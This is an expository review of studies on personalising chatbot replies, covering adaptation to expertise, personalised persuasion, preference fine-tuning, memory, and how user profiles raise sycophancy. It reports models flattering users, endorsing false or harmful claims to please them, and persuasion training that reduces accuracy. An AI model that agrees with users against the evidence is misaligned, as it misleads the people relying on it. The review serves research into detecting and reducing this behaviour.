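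| Group | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5) | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Intermediates (4) | 56.3 | 51.3 |
| Experts (4) | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| Overall | 58.1 | 62.0 |

This is one of the few studies to measure both what people achieved with adapted replies and what they thought of them. But 13 people answering eight questions give at most 104 answers, so the overall gain is at most about four extra correct answers. The gains for novices and experts and the loss for intermediates could all easily be due to chance.

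People's impressions were mixed. On five-point scales, they rated the personalised assistant slightly more helpful (3.08 against 2.84) but less easy to understand (3.46 against 3.61). They felt they had done better and with less effort, yet also reported more mental strain and frustration. Experts thought the personalised replies suited their level better, while everyone else thought the ordinary ones did. The replies for novices were longer and took longer to arrive, a drawback in a ten-minute exam.

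People also reported getting a direct answer from the personalised assistant in 23% of cases, compared with 47% for the ordinary assistant. They reported working the answer out from the reply in 35% of cases, compared with 18%. The researchers suggest that personalisation may encourage deeper thinking. Or it may have made the answer harder to find by adding explanation, since the share of guesses rose from 35% to 42%.

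Four of the novices later compared pairs of replies to their own questions without a time limit. They found the personalised reply more helpful in 79% of comparisons and easier to understand in 86%, which is consistent with 11 and 12 out of 14 comparisons. They had struggled with long replies in the exam but liked them when they had time to read. How much explanation a novice needs therefore depends on the task as well as the person, and a profile containing only the label "novice" omits the task. Users can account for both by asking for a shorter or longer answer.

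#### Inferring expertise from each question

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimates a user's expertise separately for each question. Forty students used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business, so each worked both inside and outside their own subject. Together they asked 1,270 questions, and for each one they rated their own expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The system recorded the words they typed and the timing of their keystrokes. Experts tended to type technical terms faster and more evenly, while a beginner might hesitate over "spectroscopic".

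GPT-4.1 then estimates the user's level from the question, a summary of the typing, and ten earlier questions from the same user with the user's own ratings. Its estimates differed from users' self-ratings by 0.40 levels on average. The error was 0.49 with the text alone and 0.79 with the typing alone. Park and colleagues report that their method cut the error by 66% from the best earlier method's 1.16 levels. But 651 of the 1,270 questions came from self-described novices, so a system that always guessed "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95.

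The ten earlier ratings probably account for much of the accuracy. The model is instructed to work out the user's usual level from them and, in most cases, to stay within one level of it. The estimates were worse when the examples came from other users. A product would therefore have to keep asking users how expert they are, at least at first. Typing speed also depends on the keyboard, tiredness and disability.

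The askers themselves judged the replies. In the main study, they gave replies adapted to their stated expertise an average of 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for ordinary replies. Sixteen of them later returned to rate new replies from a newer model, GPT-5.3, to 522 of their questions:

| Stated expertise | No expertise information | Adapted to stated level | Adapted to inferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
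| Novice | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Overall, replies adapted to the inferred level scored 3.98 and ordinary ones 3.59, a significant difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Replies adapted to inferred expertise did nearly as well as those adapted to stated expertise. Gains were largest at the two ends of the scale and smallest in the middle, as expected if ordinary replies are already written for intermediate readers.

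That pattern is encouraging, but people saw replies written for the wrong level only when the system misjudged their expertise. The prompt for adapted replies also contained guidance on detail, terminology and complexity that the ordinary prompt lacked. If this guidance improved the writing in general, an expert might have liked the novice's version as much as the expert's. Showing each user replies for all five levels would test whether the best version changes with expertise.

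Satisfaction also doesn't show whether the adapted replies taught people more. The students took a short quiz after each task, but every student saw both kinds of reply, so the quizzes can't separate their effects. Users' ratings of clarity are useful in themselves, but the research on learning styles shows why they can't replace a test of understanding.

#### Expertise in ordinary conversations

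Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied expertise in 25,033 real conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. GPT-4 Turbo rated the user's expertise in each conversation on a five-level scale, based on the user's messages. From the chatbot's replies, it rated the chatbot's expertise and estimated what level of user the replies seemed to be for. Three of the researchers labelled 150 conversations on a simpler three-level scale and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo at least 70% of the time.

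The classifier labelled 64% of users as novices and fewer than 7% as proficient or expert. It rated the chatbot as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. The replies seemed aimed at someone more expert than the user in 57% of conversations, and at someone less expert in only 4%.

Users at every level, including novices, tended to be more satisfied when the chatbot's replies were proficient or expert. If users needed explanations at their own level, novices should have been less satisfied with expert replies. Satisfaction fell when the user knew more than the chatbot seemed to, clearly for complex tasks (a correlation of −0.29) but barely for simple ones (−0.04). This pattern looks more like the first version of the pump example, where everyone does best with the same explanation, than like expertise reversal.

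GPT-4 estimated both satisfaction and expertise from the text of these conversations, without ratings from users, so whatever made a reply look expert to the model may also have made the user look satisfied. The chatbot's apparent expertise also mixes how difficult a reply is with how good it is. A reply that is wrong or misses the point may look like a novice's work and annoy any user, whereas an expert can write a correct explanation in plain words. The results suggest that a chatbot should know its subject, but they don't show that it should write for specialists when its reader is a beginner.

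Users did write more when the chatbot's level matched their own, which Palta and colleagues interpret as greater engagement, but people also write more when they have to clarify what they meant. The researchers stress that all their results are correlations, and recommend experiments that vary the chatbot's level.

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* cites a 2014 experiment by Srinivasan Janarthanam and Oliver Lemon in which a system helped people put equipment together. People completed the task more successfully when the system adapted its technical terms to the words each person knew. The mechanism is obvious, since someone who doesn't know what a "broadband filter" is can't plug one in. The system also only had to identify which words each person understood, which is a much narrower question than how expert they are.

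### Matching a persuasive message to its reader

Advertisers and political campaigns tailor messages to change what people think or buy. A more persuasive message isn't necessarily a better answer, because it may change the reader's mind without informing her. Persuasion experiments are still useful here because many measure the effect of tailoring on large numbers of people.

In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Sandra Matz, Jacob Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write short messages tailored to a psychological characteristic of the reader, such as a personality trait, a political ideology or a moral concern. The prompts named or described the characteristic. Some messages advertised consumer products and others called for action on climate change. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, the personalised messages were significantly more influential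 than non-personalised ones, even though the prompts were short.

The following year, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues found a smaller effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Almost 77,000 people each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their views moved on a 100-point scale of agreement. Giving the models information about the person moved views about 0.4 points further on average, compared with about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in training computation.

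Other changes unrelated to the individual were also more effective. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the best prompt, which told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than a basic one. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

Both studies found that personalisation had a positive effect, so they don't contradict each other. Their results differ partly because Matz's group relied largely on readers' own judgements of the messages, whereas Hackenburg's measured changes in opinion. It is easier to find an advertisement appealing because it mentions adventure than to change one's mind about a tax. Readers may also see that a message suits people like them and rate it as persuasive without being persuaded.

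The studies also compared personalisation with different alternatives. A short advertisement is otherwise written without any information about the reader, so a hint about her personality may help in choosing a theme. In a conversation, the person's objections appear in her messages, and even a model without a profile can respond to them. The model in Hackenburg's generic condition was therefore already adapting to the individual, and the profile could add only what the conversation hadn't revealed. Most chatbot use is more like this condition than like a printed advertisement.

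The measured benefit of personalisation also depends on what a study counts as "not personalised". Some persuasion experiments compare a message for extraverts with a message for introverts and test whether each works better on its intended readers. As with the pump explanations, the gap between intended and unintended readers can be several times larger than the gain over giving everyone the single best message.

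### Messages based on personality

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* compared personalisation with other ways to make a conversation more persuasive. In a narrower experiment, *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing someone's personality helps a model write short messages encouraging exercise when it already knows the person's situation. Ninety adults each described five moments from the past week, including where they were, their mood, the weather and their plans. For each moment, GPT-4o decided whether a message would have been appropriate and, if so, wrote one.

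For each moment, the researchers ran eight versions of the system, using four methods, each with and without the person's scores on five broad personality traits. The methods ranged from a simple prompt to a model they had trained further on people's feedback. Participants saw the messages in random order and rated them on scales such as how relevant, appropriate and engaging they were. In total, they rated 2,345 messages.

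Adding information about the reader's personality made no detectable difference to how people rated individual messages on any of the 17 outcomes, including whether a message felt personal, and the estimated effects were all very small. The more elaborate methods did no better than the simple prompt. Every version already used information about the reader's circumstances, so the result doesn't show that tailoring in general is useless.

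Hofer and colleagues did find an association when they compared participants. Because the model sometimes withheld a message, the share of a participant's messages that used personality varied between 40% and 57%. People with a higher share rated their messages more favourably on 14 of the 17 outcomes. Ratings of quality were about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale in the quarter of participants with the highest shares than in the quarter with the lowest. The researchers suggest that personality-based messages may build rapport gradually, as people do when they adapt to each other's way of speaking.

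That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the ratings of individual messages. An average participant saw 26 messages, so going from the lowest share of messages that used personality to the highest adds only four or five of them. It would be surprising if those few messages improved someone's opinion of the whole set when the same person rated them no higher than the others. Participants also saw all the messages together for a moment, which poorly imitates a relationship that develops over time.

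Differences between people are a more likely explanation. For most outcomes, between 54% and 81% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between participants, some of whom simply gave higher scores than others. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned the shares, and the model decided when to send a message based partly on what people had told it. They found only weak links between the shares and the characteristics they had recorded, but acknowledge that their design can't separate growing rapport from pre-existing differences. To test for rapport, they could randomly assign people to two groups, one getting only messages that use their personality and the other only messages that don't, and follow both for several months.

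## Whether people prefer responses adapted to them

Many people say they want a chatbot that adapts to them. In 2023, 42% of a group of 530 people mentioned personalised guidance when they described how an AI system should behave, and two years later 50% did. But people who want personalisation may not prefer the replies it produces. To find out, researchers have to let people compare replies without telling them which ones were personalised.

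Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran such a comparison with those 530 people. All of them had contributed to PRISM, the collection of real conversations on which Choi's group tested its decoder. For PRISM, 1,500 people typed requests to chatbots, saw up to four replies from different models, and rated each on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The 530 who returned in September 2025 were born in 52 countries, although nearly half lived in the UK or the US.

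Each participant compared four models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024. The generic model was the unmodified 8-billion-parameter version. The pooled model was the same version after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The individual model had the same further training but also learnt each participant's preferences from the ratings. The prompted model had no further training but had a written user profile in its prompt.

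### Training on pooled and individual preferences

Preference fine-tuning means training an existing model further on people's choices between replies. For the pooled model, Kirk and colleagues used a common method called direct preference optimisation. Each training example consists of a request $x$, a reply $y_1$ that a participant preferred, and a reply $y_2$ that the same participant liked less. The method compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a fixed copy of the starting model, $\pi_0$:

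$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred reply, and the second does the same for the other reply. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

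Before training, the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the quantity to minimise is about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other. Then $m$ rises to about 0.14 and the quantity falls to 0.63. Over thousands of examples, the model's replies become more like the ones people preferred.

None of these examples records who made the choice, so conflicting tastes largely cancel out and the pooled model mostly learns the preferences participants share. Kirk and colleagues point out that it can still adapt a little, because people with different tastes also tend to ask about different things.

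The individual model adds a list of numbers for each participant $u$, which the method builds from $K$ components that all participants share:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} V_k$$

Here $V_k$ is a shared component and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight that participant $u$ puts on it. The system places the result in front of the request, and the model processes it like ten extra tokens, although it doesn't correspond to any real words. Because the components are shared, a participant who gave few ratings can benefit from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

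Training adjusts the model, the components and the weights together. For each example, it minimises

$$-\alpha \log \sigma(m_u) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m_0)$$

where $m_u$ is the earlier quantity $m$ when the participant's own numbers precede the request, and $m_0$ is the same quantity with one generic set of numbers for everybody. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting the individual and fitting people in general. The generic set also lets the model reply to someone who has never given a rating.

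For the prompted model, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of profile. One contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. The other added a summary of the person's tastes, written by GPT-4o from their PRISM conversations and ratings. The researchers also varied whether the prompted model had 8 or 70 billion parameters.

### What the returning participants chose

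Participants completed four rounds, talking in turn about anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM hadn't covered. In each round, they typed one request, saw the four models' replies side by side, and picked their favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10, although no money changed hands.

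| Model | First choice | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Participants clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic one, and the subject of the conversation made no detectable difference to that preference. The individual model scored 5.78 points higher than the generic model, but the pooled model achieved three quarters of that gain without any information about the individual. The pooled model is a better generic model, so it is the fairer baseline. A study without it would have attributed the whole gain to personalisation. Fitting the model to the individual added 1.46 points to the pooled model's score, or about 0.06 standard deviations.

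The other measures also show a small difference. Kirk and colleagues estimate from the full rankings that the individual model would beat the pooled one in 51% of direct comparisons. The differences in first choices and prices narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Even the 1.46-point difference may be an overestimate. About 7% of conversations had a technical failure, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. The main analysis adjusts for these failures statistically. In analyses that instead excluded the affected conversations, rounds or participants, the two models' ratings differed by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, well within the margin of error.

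However, the experiment may understate what individual fitting can do. PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, and they were two years old. Their age probably wasn't a serious problem, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of a good AI system still held. The pooled model had also been trained on data from these same people, so if they returned to similar topics, it already suited them better than it would suit strangers.

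In 79% of cases, the reply participants liked most was also the one that felt most personalised to them. After the conversations, they rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. They scored the pooled model 5.5 points out of 100 higher than the generic one, although it had no way of telling who they were. They scored the prompted model, which had a profile of them, 3.9 points lower than the generic one. People seem to conclude that a reply is personalised because they like it, so their impressions are a poor measure of whether a system has used information about them.

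People's behaviour matched their stated preferences only loosely. The model they addressed first, or wrote to most, was the one they rated or ranked highest in about 30–39% of rounds, compared with 25% by chance. They did address the individual model first slightly more often than the generic one.

The prompted model's poor results may not apply to today's products. Kirk and colleagues used small models from 2024, didn't optimise their prompts, and expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. Size alone didn't help in this experiment, since participants were less likely to choose the 70-billion-parameter version first than the smaller one. The content of the profile may matter more. Models given only demographic facts had an average rating of 52, while those also given a summary of the person's tastes averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. But the first choices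 and rankings showed no clear difference between the two kinds of profile.

### How much length and style explain

The prompted model's first replies were the shortest, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned models. An extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose a reply. At that rate, being 44 characters shorter would give the prompted model 0.82 times the generic model's odds. The observed ratio was 0.80, so length could account for nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices.

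By the same rough calculation, 49 extra characters would give the fine-tuned models 1.25 times the generic model's odds. The observed figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individual one. The researchers' own adjustment for length gave similar results. After the adjustment, the prompted model had no significant disadvantage in first choices or rankings, and the pooled model's advantage was much smaller. The individual model still had a significant advantage over the generic one in choices, rankings and ratings.

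Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that fitting the individual does more than lengthen replies. They may be right, but a comparison with the generic model can't separate the effect of fitting the individual from the effect of preference training in general. Comparing the individual and pooled models at equal reply length would separate the two. The length adjustment also treats all extra text alike, though it may be padding or something the person wanted to know.

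To find out what else had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits: specificity (concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes), relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences), opinionatedness (committing to clear positions) and sycophancy. The middle column of the table compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two, and the last column shows how ratings varied with each trait when length and the other traits stayed the same.

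| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed, if the associations are causal. The fine-tuned models scored about 6.9 points higher than the other two on average. Greater specificity would explain 2.2 of those points, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking together would explain 1.8. So perhaps a quarter of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from flattery and friendliness. These figures combine the individual model with the pooled one, so they don't show that individual fitting made replies more sycophantic.

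### How well simulated users predict people

Researchers often test personalisation with simulated users, because recruiting people again after two years is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the participant's demographic details, values and description of a good AI system. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's four real conversations. In the other, it ranked the models after holding its own conversations with them.

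The simulations ranked the models in nearly the right order. GPT-4o reproduced the order exactly when it held its own conversations. When it read the real ones, it wrongly ranked the pooled model above the individual one, which is the comparison that shows whether fitting the individual helps.

Predictions for individual people were much worse. GPT-4o identified the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time from the real conversations and 32.3% of the time from its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants weren't perfectly consistent either. The model they ranked first was also the one they had rated highest in 68.8% of cases, so it wouldn't be fair to expect 100% accuracy.

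One reason for the errors is that GPT-4o favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. When it had held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%. People showed only a slight preference for the last position, at 28.6%. The researchers shuffled the order, so the bias affected all four models equally and largely cancelled out of the overall results, but it still made many individual rankings wrong. If the order were fixed, the bias could determine which model ranked best overall.

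The simulated users also talked differently from real participants, writing long, polished messages, often praising the chatbot and repeating details of their profiles. They tended to discuss remote work or universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Real participants' conversations varied most when they were about emotional wellbeing, but the simulated conversations on that subject were all much alike.

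These differences affected the models under test, which tended to become more sycophantic in the turn after a real user did, but slightly less sycophantic after a simulated user did. Better simulators than a prompted GPT-4o exist and may avoid some of these problems, but experimenters can't yet assume that a simulation of a particular person will correctly predict whether that person prefers an adapted reply.

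### Replies that use people's own memories

Chatbot products often personalise through memory, but participants in *PRISM-X* accepted this less readily than giving instructions themselves. They rated six methods for usefulness, control and comfort on a 100-point scale. Personalisation based on preferences they had written averaged about 76, followed by their ratings of replies (73), full chat history (64), demographic facts (61), personality and mood (50), and reactions recorded by a camera (36).

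*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer replies that draw on memories, using newer models and people's own questions. The 87 participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of their recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, a similarity search retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one reply with those memories and one without. The participant saw both replies without being told which was which and chose the one they would rather receive.

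The researchers gave the models one of three sets of instructions. The cautious version told them to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. The ordinary version told them to use memories where relevant, and the eager version told them to look for connections to the user's life whenever possible. These are the percentages of participants' judgements, with the rows for single models covering only the ordinary instructions:

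| Comparison | Preferred with memory | Preferred without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious instructions | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Eager instructions | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7 | 59.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1 | 34.9 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 36.5 | 15.4 |

With the ordinary instructions, people chose the reply without memory slightly more often. The gap was three points, which could easily be chance even if all 821 judgements the study kept had used these instructions. The gap of nearly 15 points with the eager instructions is less likely to be chance. It suggests that a developer who wants people to like the replies should not tell a model to personalise as much as it can.

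The differences between models are large, but no weighted average of the three models' figures can produce the overall figures for the ordinary instructions. The two sets of numbers may cover different comparisons, or one may contain an error. Until that is clear, the breakdown is only weak evidence that people like memory with GPT-5.2 and Claude but not with Gemini.

The choice of questions also limits what the overall figures can show. For each participant, a language model screened 100 pairs of replies and kept the 15 in which memory had made the largest difference, so the results don't show how often memory matters in everyday use. The extraction prompt also told ChatGPT to leave out questions that depended on an earlier conversation, which are the questions where memory should help most.

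One such question apparently got through. A participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the model had to ask what "them" meant, but with memory it identified a trilogy of Spider-Man films and suggested watching one per night. The participant slightly preferred the reply with memory, which contained a fact needed to answer the question.

Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The reply with memory scheduled the first session for noon, when the participant was usually most productive. The reply without memory suggested late morning or early afternoon, and added a practice run in the evening and a final check the next day. The participant thought this reply was much better. Knowing the participant's best hours hardly changed the advice, because the generic suggestion already covered them, and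 the more thorough plan helped more.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the 291 judgements in which someone found one reply "much better". The two strongest predictors were the number of headings and the length of the reply, and people tended to prefer more of both. The third strongest was whether the memories were relevant to the question. People also liked replies less when the replies made unwarranted assumptions about them. So format mattered at least as much as the use of memory, as length did in *PRISM-X*.

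Preferences weren't very stable either. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Automatic judges were a poor substitute for the participants. In the clear cases, GPT-5.2 picked the reply with memory 67% of the time, compared with 45% for the participants.

### Five days with one chatbot

People can notice small differences between an adapted reply and a generic one when they see them side by side, but in ordinary use they see only one reply. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, each of the 992 participants used only one version of a chatbot. They talked to it for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a strained friendship.

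The control chatbot kept no information between sessions. The memory chatbot got a summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey chatbot got a description of the person that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a questionnaire about their life, interests and psychological traits. Participants filled in the questionnaire before the trial, and half of them took at least 26 minutes.

Participants noticed the personalisation. Those with the memory chatbot rated it 0.67 standard deviations more personalised than the control group rated theirs, and those with the survey chatbot rated it 0.79 higher. But they didn't find the personalised chatbots any better. Ratings of competence and usefulness started at almost the same level in all three groups and rose at similar rates. Participants also found the personalised chatbots no friendlier, no more pleasant and no more appropriate in their responses than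 the control chatbot.

Akbulut and colleagues had preregistered their main questions, publishing them and their planned analyses in advance. Personalisation made little difference to these either. It didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, more regretful about sharing information, or more comfortable asking chatbots for advice. It also didn't make them describe their conversations as more intimate, or accept more of an AI's impossible suggestions in a final test. Competence and usefulness were exploratory measures, which the researchers didn't correct for multiple tests. Skipping the correction makes false positives more likely, but that matters little here because these measures showed no effect.

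However, the trial could have missed a small benefit. The researchers designed it to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, and individual fitting in *PRISM-X* had an effect of about 0.06, so the two results are compatible. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial that agrees with both. Giving a chatbot access to previous conversations didn't make it more appealing, but it did make people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

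#### Advice after the first session

After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with the memory chatbot and 0.41 with the survey chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport.

That can't explain the result for the memory chatbot, which had no earlier sessions to remember on the first day. It had the same personalisation instructions as the survey chatbot, which the control chatbot lacked. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this difference may explain the effect. Since the drop was nearly as large without any personal information as with it, the instructions are the more likely cause. A control chatbot with the same instructions and an empty profile would have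 separated the two explanations.

Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, and it rose fastest among people using the survey chatbot. By the fifth day, their initial shortfall had shrunk by about half.

#### Other differences between the groups

The groups did differ on a few other measures. The number of personal details people disclosed in their messages grew faster with the memory chatbot than with the control, though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. People who had used the memory chatbot also accepted more of an AI's plausible suggestions in the final test. But both personalised groups ended up less convinced than the control group that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

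These were exploratory findings among many measures, so some could easily be due to chance. One preregistered measure did show a difference after correction. People who had used the survey chatbot felt more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a human adviser, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

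Most of the measures were self-reports, which can show how people felt about the advice but not whether it was good. The trial also covered only relationship advice, on topics the researchers had chosen. In a 15-minute conversation about a friendship, the user describes the friend and the quarrel anyway, so even the control chatbot soon had most of the information it needed.

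## How information about the user increases agreement

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend often hope to hear that the friend was wrong. The chatbot gets only the user's side of the story, and if it also stores what the user values and how they see themselves, it has more material for taking their side. Akbulut's trial measured how people felt about this kind of advice. To test whether such advice is too agreeable, researchers need claims and stories for which they know a good response includes some disagreement.

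A model can agree more with a user it knows even if its general tendency to please people stays the same. Suppose that training has left it choosing the response $y$ with the highest value of

$$q(y) + \lambda\, a(y,u)$$

where $q(y)$ is how accurate and complete the response is, $a(y,u)$ is how much the user $u$ would approve of it, and $\lambda$ is the weight on approval. No model computes this sum explicitly, but training that rewards both accuracy and approval pushes in this direction. If the model knows nothing about the user, it can only go by how much users approve on average. When half of them believe a claim and half reject it, approval favours neither side, so accuracy decides the answer. Once the model knows that this user believes the claim, approval counts towards endorsing it. The model will then endorse a false claim if the extra approval, multiplied by $\lambda$, outweighs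 the loss of accuracy.

On this account, the underlying fault is the weight the model puts on approval, $\lambda$, and information about the user lets that weight affect the answer. If $\lambda$ were zero, the model would treat the claim the same way whoever made it. We should therefore expect the same user profile to affect some models much more than others.

### When agreement is a fault

Agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, measure what they call inappropriate agreement. This means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. To apply the definition, they first label how well the evidence supports each claim:

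| Label | Example or meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Cutting all carbohydrates is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Claims that evidence can't settle |
| Unverifiable | "My boss yelled at me today" |

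The study divides unverifiable claims into grounded ones, which plausibly describe real events, and distorted ones, which would worry a mental health professional. An LLM judge then rates the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it if the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 92% of 299 responses, and with experts on 93% of another 99.

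A response can count as inappropriate agreement without stating anything false. In one example, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The faulty response calls the science complex and still debated, although the evidence is firmly against the claim. In another, a parent whose daughter fell ill from mould plans to use several fake accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A good response sympathises with the parent's anger but still objects to the fake reviews. Because a response can be warm and still disagree, measuring only how supportive it sounds doesn't show whether the model failed to correct the user.

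### Profiles that match the person asking

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test called SycoDrift from 953 invented people with detailed histories. Language models wrote 3,298 messages, each on behalf of one of these people and designed to draw inappropriate agreement. The messages make claims about facts, moral disputes, the user's view of themselves, the user's own plans or work, and the nature of AI.

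Fourteen models answered each probe with no information about the user and under 12 other conditions. In some, a one-paragraph profile came first, describing either the person for whom the researchers had written the probe (a matched profile) or somebody else (a mismatched one). In others, the model also saw 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, either with one of the invented people or about unrelated mathematics, science and coding. These are the average changes in the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the probe alone:

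| What came before the probe | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
| Matched profile, then that person's conversations | +3.53 |
| Matched profile, then technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Mismatched profile | Little change |
| Technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

The average rate without added information was roughly 22%, so a matched profile increased inappropriate agreement by almost a third. Extra text alone can't explain this, because neither a mismatched profile nor a long technical conversation had a similar effect. But personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from a different person, so part of the effect may come from the social character of the material rather than what it reveals about the user.

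The profile mattered less when other text separated it from the probe. With the technical conversation in between, it added 3.87 points instead of 6.97, which suggests that distance alone removes nearly half of its effect. With the person's own conversations in between, it added only 1.82 points, probably because those already revealed much of what it contained. Products that insert a profile immediately before each question use the arrangement that did the most harm here.

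Every model inappropriately agreed with the user more often when given a matched profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because the models differ so much, the average increase of 7 points is hard to treat as a general effect of using profiles. Developers can apparently build a model that still corrects the user when given a profile.

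The wording of the probe made more difference than the profile. With no information about the user, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of probes in which the user was defensive or wanted validation, and with 14.0% of those in which the user invited criticism. The claims in the two groups weren't identical, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Even so, the gap is nearly three times the average effect of a matched profile, and any user can ask for criticism.

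The profile raised inappropriate agreement by a similar amount whether being wrong could do the user serious harm (6.99 points) or moderate harm (6.94 points).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that their figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. Their invented people express preferences more clearly and consistently than real users do, and every probe concerns something that matters to the person in the profile. A real profile would usually have less to do with the question. SycoDrift also contains no plainly correct claims, so its results can't show whether a profile makes a model worse at recognising errors, which would be a loss of judgement, or makes it agree with everything.

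### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real people's chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked GPT-4.1 Mini the everyday questions they would normally ask a chatbot. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects from coursework to household repairs.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that they had. A response counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations:

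| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

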